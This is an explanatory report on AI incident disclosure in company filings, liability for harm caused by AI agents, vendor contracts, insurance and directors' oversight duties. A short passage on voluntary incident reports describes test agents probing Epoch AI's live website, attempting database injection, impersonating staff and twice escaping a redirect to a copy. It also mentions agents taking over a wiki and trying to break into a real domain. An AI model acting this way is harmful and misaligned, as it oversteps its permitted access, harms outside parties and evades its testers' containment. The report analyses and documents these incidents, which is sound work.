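Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked the stricter question of whether an investor could find the incident in the company's filings. They fixed their main method in advance and matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current filings for the 12 months after each incident.

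| What they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the technology or the kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general warnings were often a poor fit. Only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm.

Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as the most their coding supports, because a second coder disagreed with them about all three incidents in the second row. Their search might have missed some reports, so they also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents. They found no new disclosures, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, companies would have specifically disclosed fewer than 30 of the 307 incidents.

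Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its driverless-car unit. Companies disclosed the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other content, and the 57 errors by generative AI, only in general terms, if at all.

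Chincholikar and Chawla warn that these figures do not show that any company broke the rules. An incident may not have been material, the company may have been only indirectly involved, or it may have told investors in a press release or an earnings call, which the study did not search. Allmendinger and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. The two studies found similar shares of incidents that companies reported themselves, 1.3% and 1.7%, but the studies use the same database and cover many of the same companies, so they only partly confirm each other.

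### How warnings can spread while reports stay rare

General warnings about AI risk have become common. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that among more than 7,000 US companies, the share warning of AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

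UK-listed companies show the same pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 of their annual reports. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a substantive disclosure of AI risk. Only seven reports across all years disclosed any harm.

Warnings about AI can become more common while reports of actual incidents stay rare, because the surveys count companies or annual reports and the incident studies count incidents. In the surveys, a single sentence about AI risk can be enough for a company or report to be counted. If 100 companies each had five incidents in a year, 72 of them warned about AI, and one described a single incident, then 72% of companies would have disclosed an AI risk but only 0.2% of incidents would have been disclosed to investors.

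Companies also seem to have added warnings because of widespread public attention to AI rather than failures of their own systems. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company.

Something similar had happened with cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to warn about attacks regardless of how exposed they were, and the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

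### Too small for investors, or outside the investor test

Most AI incidents may be too small for investors to care about. One misleading answer from Google's search engine costs Alphabet almost nothing compared with its revenue. Chincholikar and Chawla's data slightly support this explanation. The five companies with the most incidents, all very large, disclosed 3 of their 254 incidents specifically or through a legal consequence, while the other 16 companies disclosed 4 of 53, though General Motors accounts for three of those four.

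Company size alone cannot explain disclosure, because the same company discloses some harms far more often than others. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and 0% at Microsoft, and 61% and 4% at Meta.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose a harm in their filings mainly when someone can make them pay for it. A person whose data has leaked can complain or claim compensation, whereas disinformation harms the public and rarely gives any one person a claim. Fraud fits this explanation too, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies never disclosed the risk type for 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a platform, for example to run scam adverts with deepfakes.

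The two explanations are related. An incident can be immaterial to investors because the people it harmed cannot make the company pay. The filings may therefore serve the law's purpose and still be a poor record of harm. The absence of a risk factor is very little evidence of whether a company's AI hurts people.

Proposals to change this differ in whom they would help. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI disclosures to existing filings, along the lines of the SEC's cyber rule. The SEC would specify which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company must correct for many customers. Investors would probably get more reports like Zillow's, but the Turkish news outlets would not benefit unless their losses also led to losses for Alphabet. The SEC has so far declined to adopt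 AI-specific disclosure rules.

Allmendinger and colleagues favour either double materiality or fines large enough to make harm to others a financial risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. A weakness of double materiality is that companies would still judge which impacts are material. In European sustainability reports, they are already less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers.

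### Reports that no rule requires

Some organisations voluntarily publish reports of incidents. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers that did not exist, and in doing so probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to inject commands into its database and posed as its staff. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data.

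Both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that Trajectory Labs described its failings in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Another company can act on such a detail, for example by naming a deputy. Epoch AI proposed that testers obtain consent beforehand, monitor agents actively and report fully afterwards.

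Neely argues that the two organisations were candid because each knew that the other would publish, but concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. If Neely is right, voluntary reporting will work worst where nobody outside the company knows about the failure. If the invoice agent overpays a supplier who keeps quiet, the company faces no such pressure to disclose the error.

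Other testers have published similar accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported malicious activity by agents on the developer platform GitHub, and told GitHub before publishing. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that its engineers invented a company name for a test without noticing that it matched a real web domain, which some models then tried to break into.

AI developers also disclose incidents, but sometimes late. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026, together with six further incidents. Yet Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki for many months before the case became public. Outsiders can fill only some of the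 gaps. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* documents agent activity that observers find on the public internet, and in one case the observers could identify neither the model nor its operator.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

There is some evidence that disclosure makes companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite one study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another, AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

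It is less clear that today's AI disclosures change how companies behave. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press, not to securities filings. They think filings may help indirectly, because a company that has disclosed a risk may start to monitor it, but they did not test this.

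The mining and audit studies both concern specific records of performance. A warning that AI may be flawed gives outsiders nothing to compare, so these studies support publishing error rates much more than adding warnings. The invoice company could publish its wrong payments per 1,000 and the money it failed to recover. It should also publish how many payments it checked, because a company that checks many will find more errors than a rival that checks few.

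## Who pays when an agent causes harm: vendor contracts and liability

Suppose the invoice agent sends €60,000 meant for a supplier to a stranger's account, and the stranger disappears. The invoice company almost certainly still owes the supplier the money, because paying a stranger does not settle that debt. Whether it can pass the loss on to the vendor that built the agent depends on their contract. Whoever ends up owing the money must also be able to pay, which depends on their assets and insurance.

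A contract settles only how the vendor and its customer share the loss. The supplier never signed it, so a clause limiting the vendor's liability to €120,000 does not reduce what the supplier can claim from the invoice company. A contract between two companies also cannot stop a public authority from suing, as California did over OpenAI's agents. Even if the vendor promises to cover every loss, the customer can recover only what the vendor is able to pay.

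### Why companies are responsible for what their agents do

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. An AI agent is software, not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone money. Courts have to look for a person or company to hold liable, and the most obvious candidate is the company that deployed the agent.

The best-known case concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the airline did not accept applications after the trip, as a page linked in the answer explained. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

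In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another.

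The decision is well known, but its legal weight is limited. As Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court and does not bind other judges. It rests on negligence, since the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

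US law on electronic transactions leads to a similar result for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person's review) to form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that a contract remains valid even though an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound.

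If the invoice agent accepts a supplier's three-year terms to download a €200 invoice, the company cannot escape those terms merely because no employee read them. It could still argue that the supplier knew the agent had no authority to accept them, or noticed an obvious mistake and took advantage of it. Both laws date from around 2000, when such programs followed fixed rules, so it is less certain how courts will treat an agent that chooses its own steps.

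### When a vendor may be directly liable: Mobley v. Workday

An injured person may also be able to sue the vendor. The most important test of this is a US case against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes.

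In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the legal theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, is the employers' agent because they have delegated part of their hiring to it. US employment discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

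In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

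No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two 10 November filings asking Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

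According to HR Dive, Workday also argues more broadly that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share.

Another difficulty is that an employer is supposed to control its agent, yet cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, which employers keep because they can switch features off, override results and end the contract. On this view, a vendor can be liable if its software scores or rejects applicants, but not if it only supplies a database. Chang also argues that the theory still holds even though the federal government withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, because it rests on the wording of the statute and long-standing agency law.

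If Mobley wins, applicants will have a second company to sue, but employers will remain responsible for their own hiring. The case would do little to help the invoice company's suppliers, because it relies on discrimination laws that explicitly cover an employer's agents.

### What the EU's product rules change on 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, so a vendor that puts a new model into an existing agent should check whether they apply.

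The directive protects only people, not companies, and covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data with any professional use. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim.

| Harm caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
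|---|---|
| An agent turns off a home's heating, and burst pipes ruin the furniture | Yes |
| An agent permanently deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a company's customer database | No, the victim is a company |
| The invoice agent fails to pay a self-employed supplier | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring agent rejects an applicant because of age | No, although discrimination law may help |

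The directive therefore matters most to vendors of agents that consumers use or that control physical equipment. A deployer can also count as a manufacturer if it sells a vendor's agent under its own brand, or if it substantially modifies an agent without the vendor's consent and then puts it into use.

For the harms it covers, the directive makes claims easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. It cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

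No contract can limit these rights of the injured person, but companies can agree on how to share the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer may waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplied a defective software component.

One defence that could be important for AI is that a manufacturer is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Countries may keep or introduce exceptions to this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. The law firm also found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, while twelve other countries had drafts. Victims generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so people in countries that miss the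 deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

### What standard vendor terms leave to the customer

Most losses from business agents fall outside the new EU rules, so the vendor contract matters a lot. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, describes how standard technology contracts leave most of the risk with the customer.

Vendors usually supply software "as is", meaning they do not promise that it is accurate, reliable or suitable for the customer's purpose. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the vendor may not have broken any promise. Some vendors also state in their terms that customers should not rely on the output, which makes little sense when the agent itself acts on that output.

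Indemnities (promises to cover the other party's losses from specified claims) tend to be narrow, and many cover only intellectual property claims. In *Anthropic Indemnification*, Durner quotes Anthropic's promise to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services and outputs. That promise would not help a company facing claims from an unpaid supplier or a rejected job applicant.

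Contracts also commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and any "indirect" or "consequential" loss. Clifford Chance points out that these are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. A cap then limits liability for other losses, often to a year's fees. In some countries, the law prevents vendors from excluding liability for a few serious harms, such as death caused by negligence.

The customer is usually responsible for complying with the law, even though the vendor largely controls how the agent behaves. An employer might have to explain to a regulator why an agent rejected a job applicant, but have no contractual right to see the agent's logs.

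Anthropic and Cohere, which both develop language models, have similar liability clauses, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to organisations that build on its models, limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. They also exclude indirect losses, in which they include lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Cohere's terms cap liability at the fees paid or payable in the 12 months before the claim, and also exclude indirect losses.

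Both caps protect customers as well as vendors, but they favor vendors. A faulty agent can cost a customer many times the fees it pays, while customers have fewer ways to cause the vendor a loss of that size.

### What the invoice company could recover

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent send €3 million to the wrong accounts, and none of it comes back. To recover anything from the vendor, the company must show that the vendor broke a promise and that the contract does not exclude this kind of loss. Even then, it can recover no more than the cap.

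| Contract with the vendor | Most the company can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "As is", so the vendor broke no promise | €0 | 0% |
| Promise broken, but the loss is excluded | €0 | 0% |
| Loss covered, cap of one year's fees | €120,000 | 4% |
| Loss covered, cap of five times annual fees | €600,000 | 20% |
| Separate cap of €3 million for wrong payments | €3 million | 100% |

The share could be smaller than 4%. If the company pays monthly and the fault occurs after three months, it has paid only €30,000 in fees, or 1% of the loss. If the cap applies to all claims together, the company might receive no compensation for a second fault that year.

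However, some recipients usually return the money. If the company ends up losing a fifth of its wrong payments, as assumed earlier, its loss is €600,000. A cap of one year's fees would cover 20% of that loss, and a cap of five times that amount would cover all of it. The 4% figure applies when the company recovers none of the money, for example because it went to fraudsters.

The parties may also disagree about whether a wrong payment is an indirect loss. The company could argue that the money left its account as an immediate result of the fault. The vendor could reply that it sold software, and that the payments resulted from how the customer used it. The company can avoid this dispute if the contract lists wrong payments, and the cost of recovering them, as direct losses.

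### Terms worth asking for

Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms. The table lists the main ones, with invented figures for the invoice company.

| Term | Possible wording for the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Warranty on permissions | The agent will take only the actions on an agreed list |
| Warranty on accuracy | The agent will make fewer than 7 errors in 3,000 randomly chosen payments |
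| Indemnity for the agent's actions | The vendor covers claims by suppliers whom the agent failed to pay |
| Higher cap for named harms | €3 million for wrong payments, one year's fees for other losses |
| Access to logs | The company can export every action, with the model version and instructions |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, with both versions available during that time |
| Right to suspend | The company can stop the agent at once, even if the vendor objects |
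| Help in investigations | The vendor explains the cause of a fault within five working days |
| Incident notice | The vendor reports a fault found at any customer within 24 hours |

The accuracy warranty follows advice in Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026). The law firm suggests statistical thresholds, because one successful test of an agent proves little. The limit in the table is also the invoice company's drift alarm limit, so one sample of checked payments would be enough to check both the warranty and the alarm.

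The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that indemnities not count towards the liability cap. As a compromise, it suggests "supercaps", higher limits for specific harms such as data breaches. It predicts that some vendors will refuse an indemnity for biased or inaccurate output, and advises customers to ask for better error detection or human review instead.

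Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "kill-switch" rights, which let a customer suspend an agent even if the vendor disagrees. Some contracts also require the vendor to retrain a model within a set time after a serious problem, because a patch may not fix it.

Logs, notice and suspension rights cost a vendor much less than a higher cap, and they may be worth more to the customer. Suppose the €3 million leaves the company's account over ten days, at €300,000 a day. If the company learns of the fault after one day and suspends the agent, it saves €2.7 million. Raising the cap from one year's fees to five would let it recover at most another €480,000.

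### When several parties contributed to the harm

Mayer Brown proposes that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the risk that comes with it. It admits that this is often hard to apply, because poor data, model changes and outages may all contribute to one failure. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem.

Suppose the invoice company has allowed the agent to change suppliers' bank details, and the agent does so because of a forged email. The vendor will blame the company for granting the permission. A warranty that the agent stays within its permissions doesn't help, because the agent had permission to make the change. The company would also need a warranty about the task, such as one that the agent never changes bank details based on an email. If the vendor's installation guide recommended full access, the vendor should bear part of the loss, and so should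 an integrator that configured the account.

Liability is less clear if an employee approved the agent's action. Suppose a clerk approves a payment of €90,000 to a fraudster. The vendor will say that the customer made the final decision, which puts the blame on a reviewer who may have had little chance of spotting the fraud. The National Law Review advises the parties to specify how human review affects the vendor's liability, and advises the customer to keep records of its reviews. A reasonable clause would relieve the vendor of liability only for errors that were visible on the approval screen. The customer's records could also help the vendor, for example if a log shows that the clerk approved the payment after four seconds.

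A customer has its strongest claim against a vendor when the vendor's update caused the agent's errors, because the customer did not choose the change and may not have known about it. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version so that the customer can compare the two and prove the cause.

The vendor may not have known that its model provider had changed the model. The National Law Review argues that vendors should accept responsibility for the suppliers they choose, while Mayer Brown notes that integrators resist guaranteeing tools they do not control. If the vendor pays the model provider €2 million a year and the provider's liability is capped at one year's fees, the vendor can recover at most €2 million, however much it owes its own customers.

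Two companies' agents may also make deals with each other. Suppose a supplier's agent offers faster delivery for a 15% higher price, and the invoice company's agent accepts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, this can be a valid contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. If the companies dispute the deal, the terms of their vendor contracts cannot resolve it, because neither company has a contract with the other's vendor.

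The same act gives some relief for mistakes, but mainly to individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's program. It gives less help to a company whose own agent made the error. However, if two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party may be able to cancel an error the procedure would have caught. The companies could therefore agree that a person at each must confirm any price change. An even simpler option would be to agree that no new price is binding until both people have confirmed it.

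### The vendors' case for caps

Vendors have a good argument against unlimited liability. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers like the invoice company and earns €24 million a year from them. One faulty update could affect all of them at once. If each lost €3 million, the total would be €600 million, or 25 years of the vendor's revenue. A cap of one year's fees would limit the vendor's liability to €24 million, and a cap of five times that would limit it to €120 million.

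The vendor also cannot control how much is at stake. A customer might use the same €120,000 licence to make payments that average €500 or €50,000. Mayer Brown adds that neither side can model the risk well, because the technology is new and its behaviour varies. Morgan Lewis finds that vendors tend to prefer shared responsibility, with each party answering for the processes it controls.

In principle, a customer can pay for a higher cap. If the chance of a €3 million loss is 2% a year, raising the cap from €120,000 to €600,000 is worth €9,600 a year on average, or 8% of the licence fee. The vendor would want more than that, because all its customers could make claims in the same year.

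The main objection is that low caps weaken the vendor's reason to prevent harm. Suppose extra testing costs the vendor €1 million a year and halves the 2% chance of the faulty update, preventing an average of €6 million in losses a year. If caps equal one year's fees, the testing reduces the vendor's expected liability by only €240,000 a year, which is less than it costs. The reduction rises to €1.2 million if caps are five times the annual fees, enough to cover the cost of testing.

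This assumes the vendor could pay €120 million, which is unlikely without insurance. The vendor would also lose customers after such a failure, so it has some reason to test even when the cap is low. Still, a moderately higher cap for a few named harms seems better than either extreme, since it gives the vendor more to lose without making it liable for more than it can pay.

### Customers who cannot negotiate

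Most small customers have to accept the terms a vendor offers. Clifford Chance acknowledges that customers may not be able to negotiate over off-the-shelf tools. Its advice on warranties and higher liability caps is mainly useful to companies that pay large fees or buy a lot from the same vendor.

Some of the smallest businesses may be on consumer terms. Anthropic's consumer terms cover individual Claude plans, including use of its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork through them. According to ConductAtlas, the terms limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or what the user paid over six months, whichever is greater. A self-employed designer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 if an agent destroyed $10,000 worth of work. The terms also make users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

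The law offers limited help. UK courts, for example, can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability limit in one business's standard terms with another, but many international contracts are exempt. Suing over a few thousand pounds may also cost more than the claim is worth. A trade association could negotiate better terms for many small members. Clifford Chance also expects vendors to improve their terms as agents spread, as happened with cloud software.

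Until then, a small customer has to rely mainly on its own controls. It can keep backups the agent cannot reach, refuse to let the agent take irreversible actions, and keep only a small balance in the account the agent uses. If that account holds €5,000 and has no overdraft, the agent can lose at most €5,000 from it.

### Insurance and the ability to pay

A vendor that owes more than it has cannot pay in full, even if its contract requires it to. The National Law Review therefore advises customers to require vendors to carry insurance for technology errors, cyber incidents and media liability, to name the customer as an additional insured, and to provide proof of cover on request.

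The customer should also ask about the policy's total limit. If the vendor's policy pays at most €10 million a year and all 200 customers claim at once, they receive an average of €50,000 each.

The invoice company's own insurance may have gaps as well. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, crime policies cover theft and fraud, and cyber policies typically cover attacks and system failures. A payment that the agent sends to the wrong supplier by mistake might not fall under any of them. If a policy does not mention AI, the company and its insurer could dispute after a loss whether it applies.

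Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. General liability policies rarely cover losses like the invoice agent's wrong payments, so these exclusions would make little difference to them. A similar exclusion in a professional liability or crime policy could matter much more, so the company should check each policy when it renews.

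Others sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. This could cover losses if the invoice agent's error rate tripled, but probably not losses from the 500 errors a year it made from the beginning. To claim, the company using the agent would need a record of the original error rate and enough sampled payments to show that the rate had risen.

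Insurers have good reason to ask about controls, which affect the size of a claim. A 2% annual chance of losing €3 million costs €60,000 a year on average, half as much as the agent's licence. The average would fall to €6,000 if the loss were limited to €300,000 by caps on payments and a delay before they leave the bank. One US start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and also insures them.

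Insurers' requirements could reach small companies that no regulator or large customer would inspect. But an insurer can more easily confirm that a control exists than that it works. If it gave a discount for human approval of large payments, a company whose reviewers catch one error in seven might pay the same premium as one whose reviewers catch six in seven. The insurer could better judge the control by asking applicants for the results of tests with planted errors.

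Reed Smith advises companies to recheck their insurance policies against the EU's new product liability rules, which extend to lost data and psychological injury. For vendors, this means checking that their insurance covers claims from consumers as well as business customers. Insurers, like vendors, could face many claims in the same week after one bad update, because thousands of policyholders may use agents built on the same few models. Insurers can respond by capping their total payouts, which would leave companies least protected against the most widespread failures.

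## What directors must oversee and how they can check the controls

When neither a vendor nor an insurer covers a loss, the company bears it. In Delaware, its shareholders can sue the directors for breaching their duty of oversight, but a board can fulfil that duty without knowing whether the controls on its AI agents work.

### Two ways to breach the duty

Directors' duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 ruling by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes. Caremark, a healthcare company, had agreed to pay about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients, and shareholders blamed the directors. Law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously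 failing to monitor it.

Both require bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The law firm Goodwin (2019) quotes the usual test, that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the claim against the bank's directors because the board had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed.

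The same ruling made oversight part of directors' duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so directors who lose an oversight case may have to pay personally. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so the damages go to the company and an unpaid supplier receives nothing.

A claim has a better chance if the board had no oversight system at all. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that inspections had found increasingly serious problems beforehand, and according to Mondaq, there was no record of the board ever discussing them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived the shareholders' claim. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical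 Subjects* (2019), the claim was that the directors had failed to monitor food safety, a "mission critical" issue for an ice cream maker.

Boeing's directors have faced two such cases, both before Judge Morgan Zurn. The first followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that Zurn found the shareholders had sufficiently alleged both kinds of breach: the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash, and it ignored red flags before the second. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

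After the two crashes, Boeing's board created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and managers began to present safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing jet in midair. Shareholders sued again, but Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represents Boeing, reports that the court agreed with the company that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) explains that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows it, and that many of the warnings were too general.

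The two cases differ mainly in what the board's records contained. Shareholders must allege specific facts that suggest bad faith before they can question any director under oath, so they depend largely on minutes and reports the company hands over. If those documents describe regular discussion of a risk, bad faith is hard to infer. Zurn also refused to treat detailed reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which weakens the argument that a board is safer if it knows less. But the same logic could protect directors who carefully document their discussions of useless reports.

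The judge who decided Caremark called the claim that directors failed in their oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", but some of these claims do proceed. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one that survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025. In July 2025, an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first such case involving a public company's director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

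Australian law is stricter, because carelessness is enough for a breach and the companies regulator can sue directors itself. In the Centro case (2011), the directors of a property group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the outside auditors also missed the mistake, but the Federal Court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves. The penalties were mild, and the non-executive directors paid no fine. By that standard, directors who never asked for an important AI agent's error rate might be in breach because a careful director would have asked.

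### Whether the duty covers AI agents

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim over AI by May 2026. In June, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* still found no final decision, and the Boeing ruling in August concerned aircraft. The case for a duty to oversee AI agents is therefore argued from older rulings. It has four premises, each open to challenge: agents are central to the business, their failures are foreseeable, the board could set up a system to report those failures, and directors who ignore its warnings act in bad faith.

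The law firm Akerman argues that directors' duty of oversight extends to AI when AI is central to the enterprise. For most companies it is not, at least so far. Even in IT, only 12% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents. The agent's task matters more than the fact that it uses AI. If a manufacturer's invoice agent makes two mistakes a day, the company has an accounting problem, which is far less serious than listeria in an ice cream factory. But if a bank relies on AI to detect money laundering, one of Matera's examples, a failure may break the law.

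**AI agents' failures are foreseeable.** Most S&P 500 companies now name AI as a material risk in their filings, and directors who signed such a filing can hardly call an AI failure unimaginable. The Boeing ruling limits this argument. A news story about an agent that deleted a database doesn't warn directors that their invoice agent will pay a fraudster, because the harms are too different. Directors could therefore ignore the story without consciously disregarding a red flag. But a general risk is still a good reason to set up a reporting system, so the limit applies only to the second kind of breach, consciously disregarding red flags.

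**A reporting system is feasible.** Clerks at the invoice company can check a random sample of payments and count the wrong ones without understanding the model. Bongiorno and colleagues do point out that AI systems often work as black boxes, which complicates monitoring. Matera adds that companies increasingly use AI to select which warnings reach the board, so a quarter with few warnings may mean only that the AI has missed something. The law, however, requires a good-faith effort and, as the Boeing court put it, "does not demand omniscience". Monitoring is harder for an agent that ranks job applicants, because nobody can easily establish which ranking was right.

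**Ignoring a warning shows bad faith.** Directors may have read the warning and decided that the remedy cost too much. If the invoice company's board learns that clerks catch one error in seven and accepts this because the losses are small, it has made a business judgement, which Delaware courts rarely second-guess. It would be different if an internal review found that a hiring agent was unlawfully rejecting older applicants and the board did nothing for a year, because directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable.

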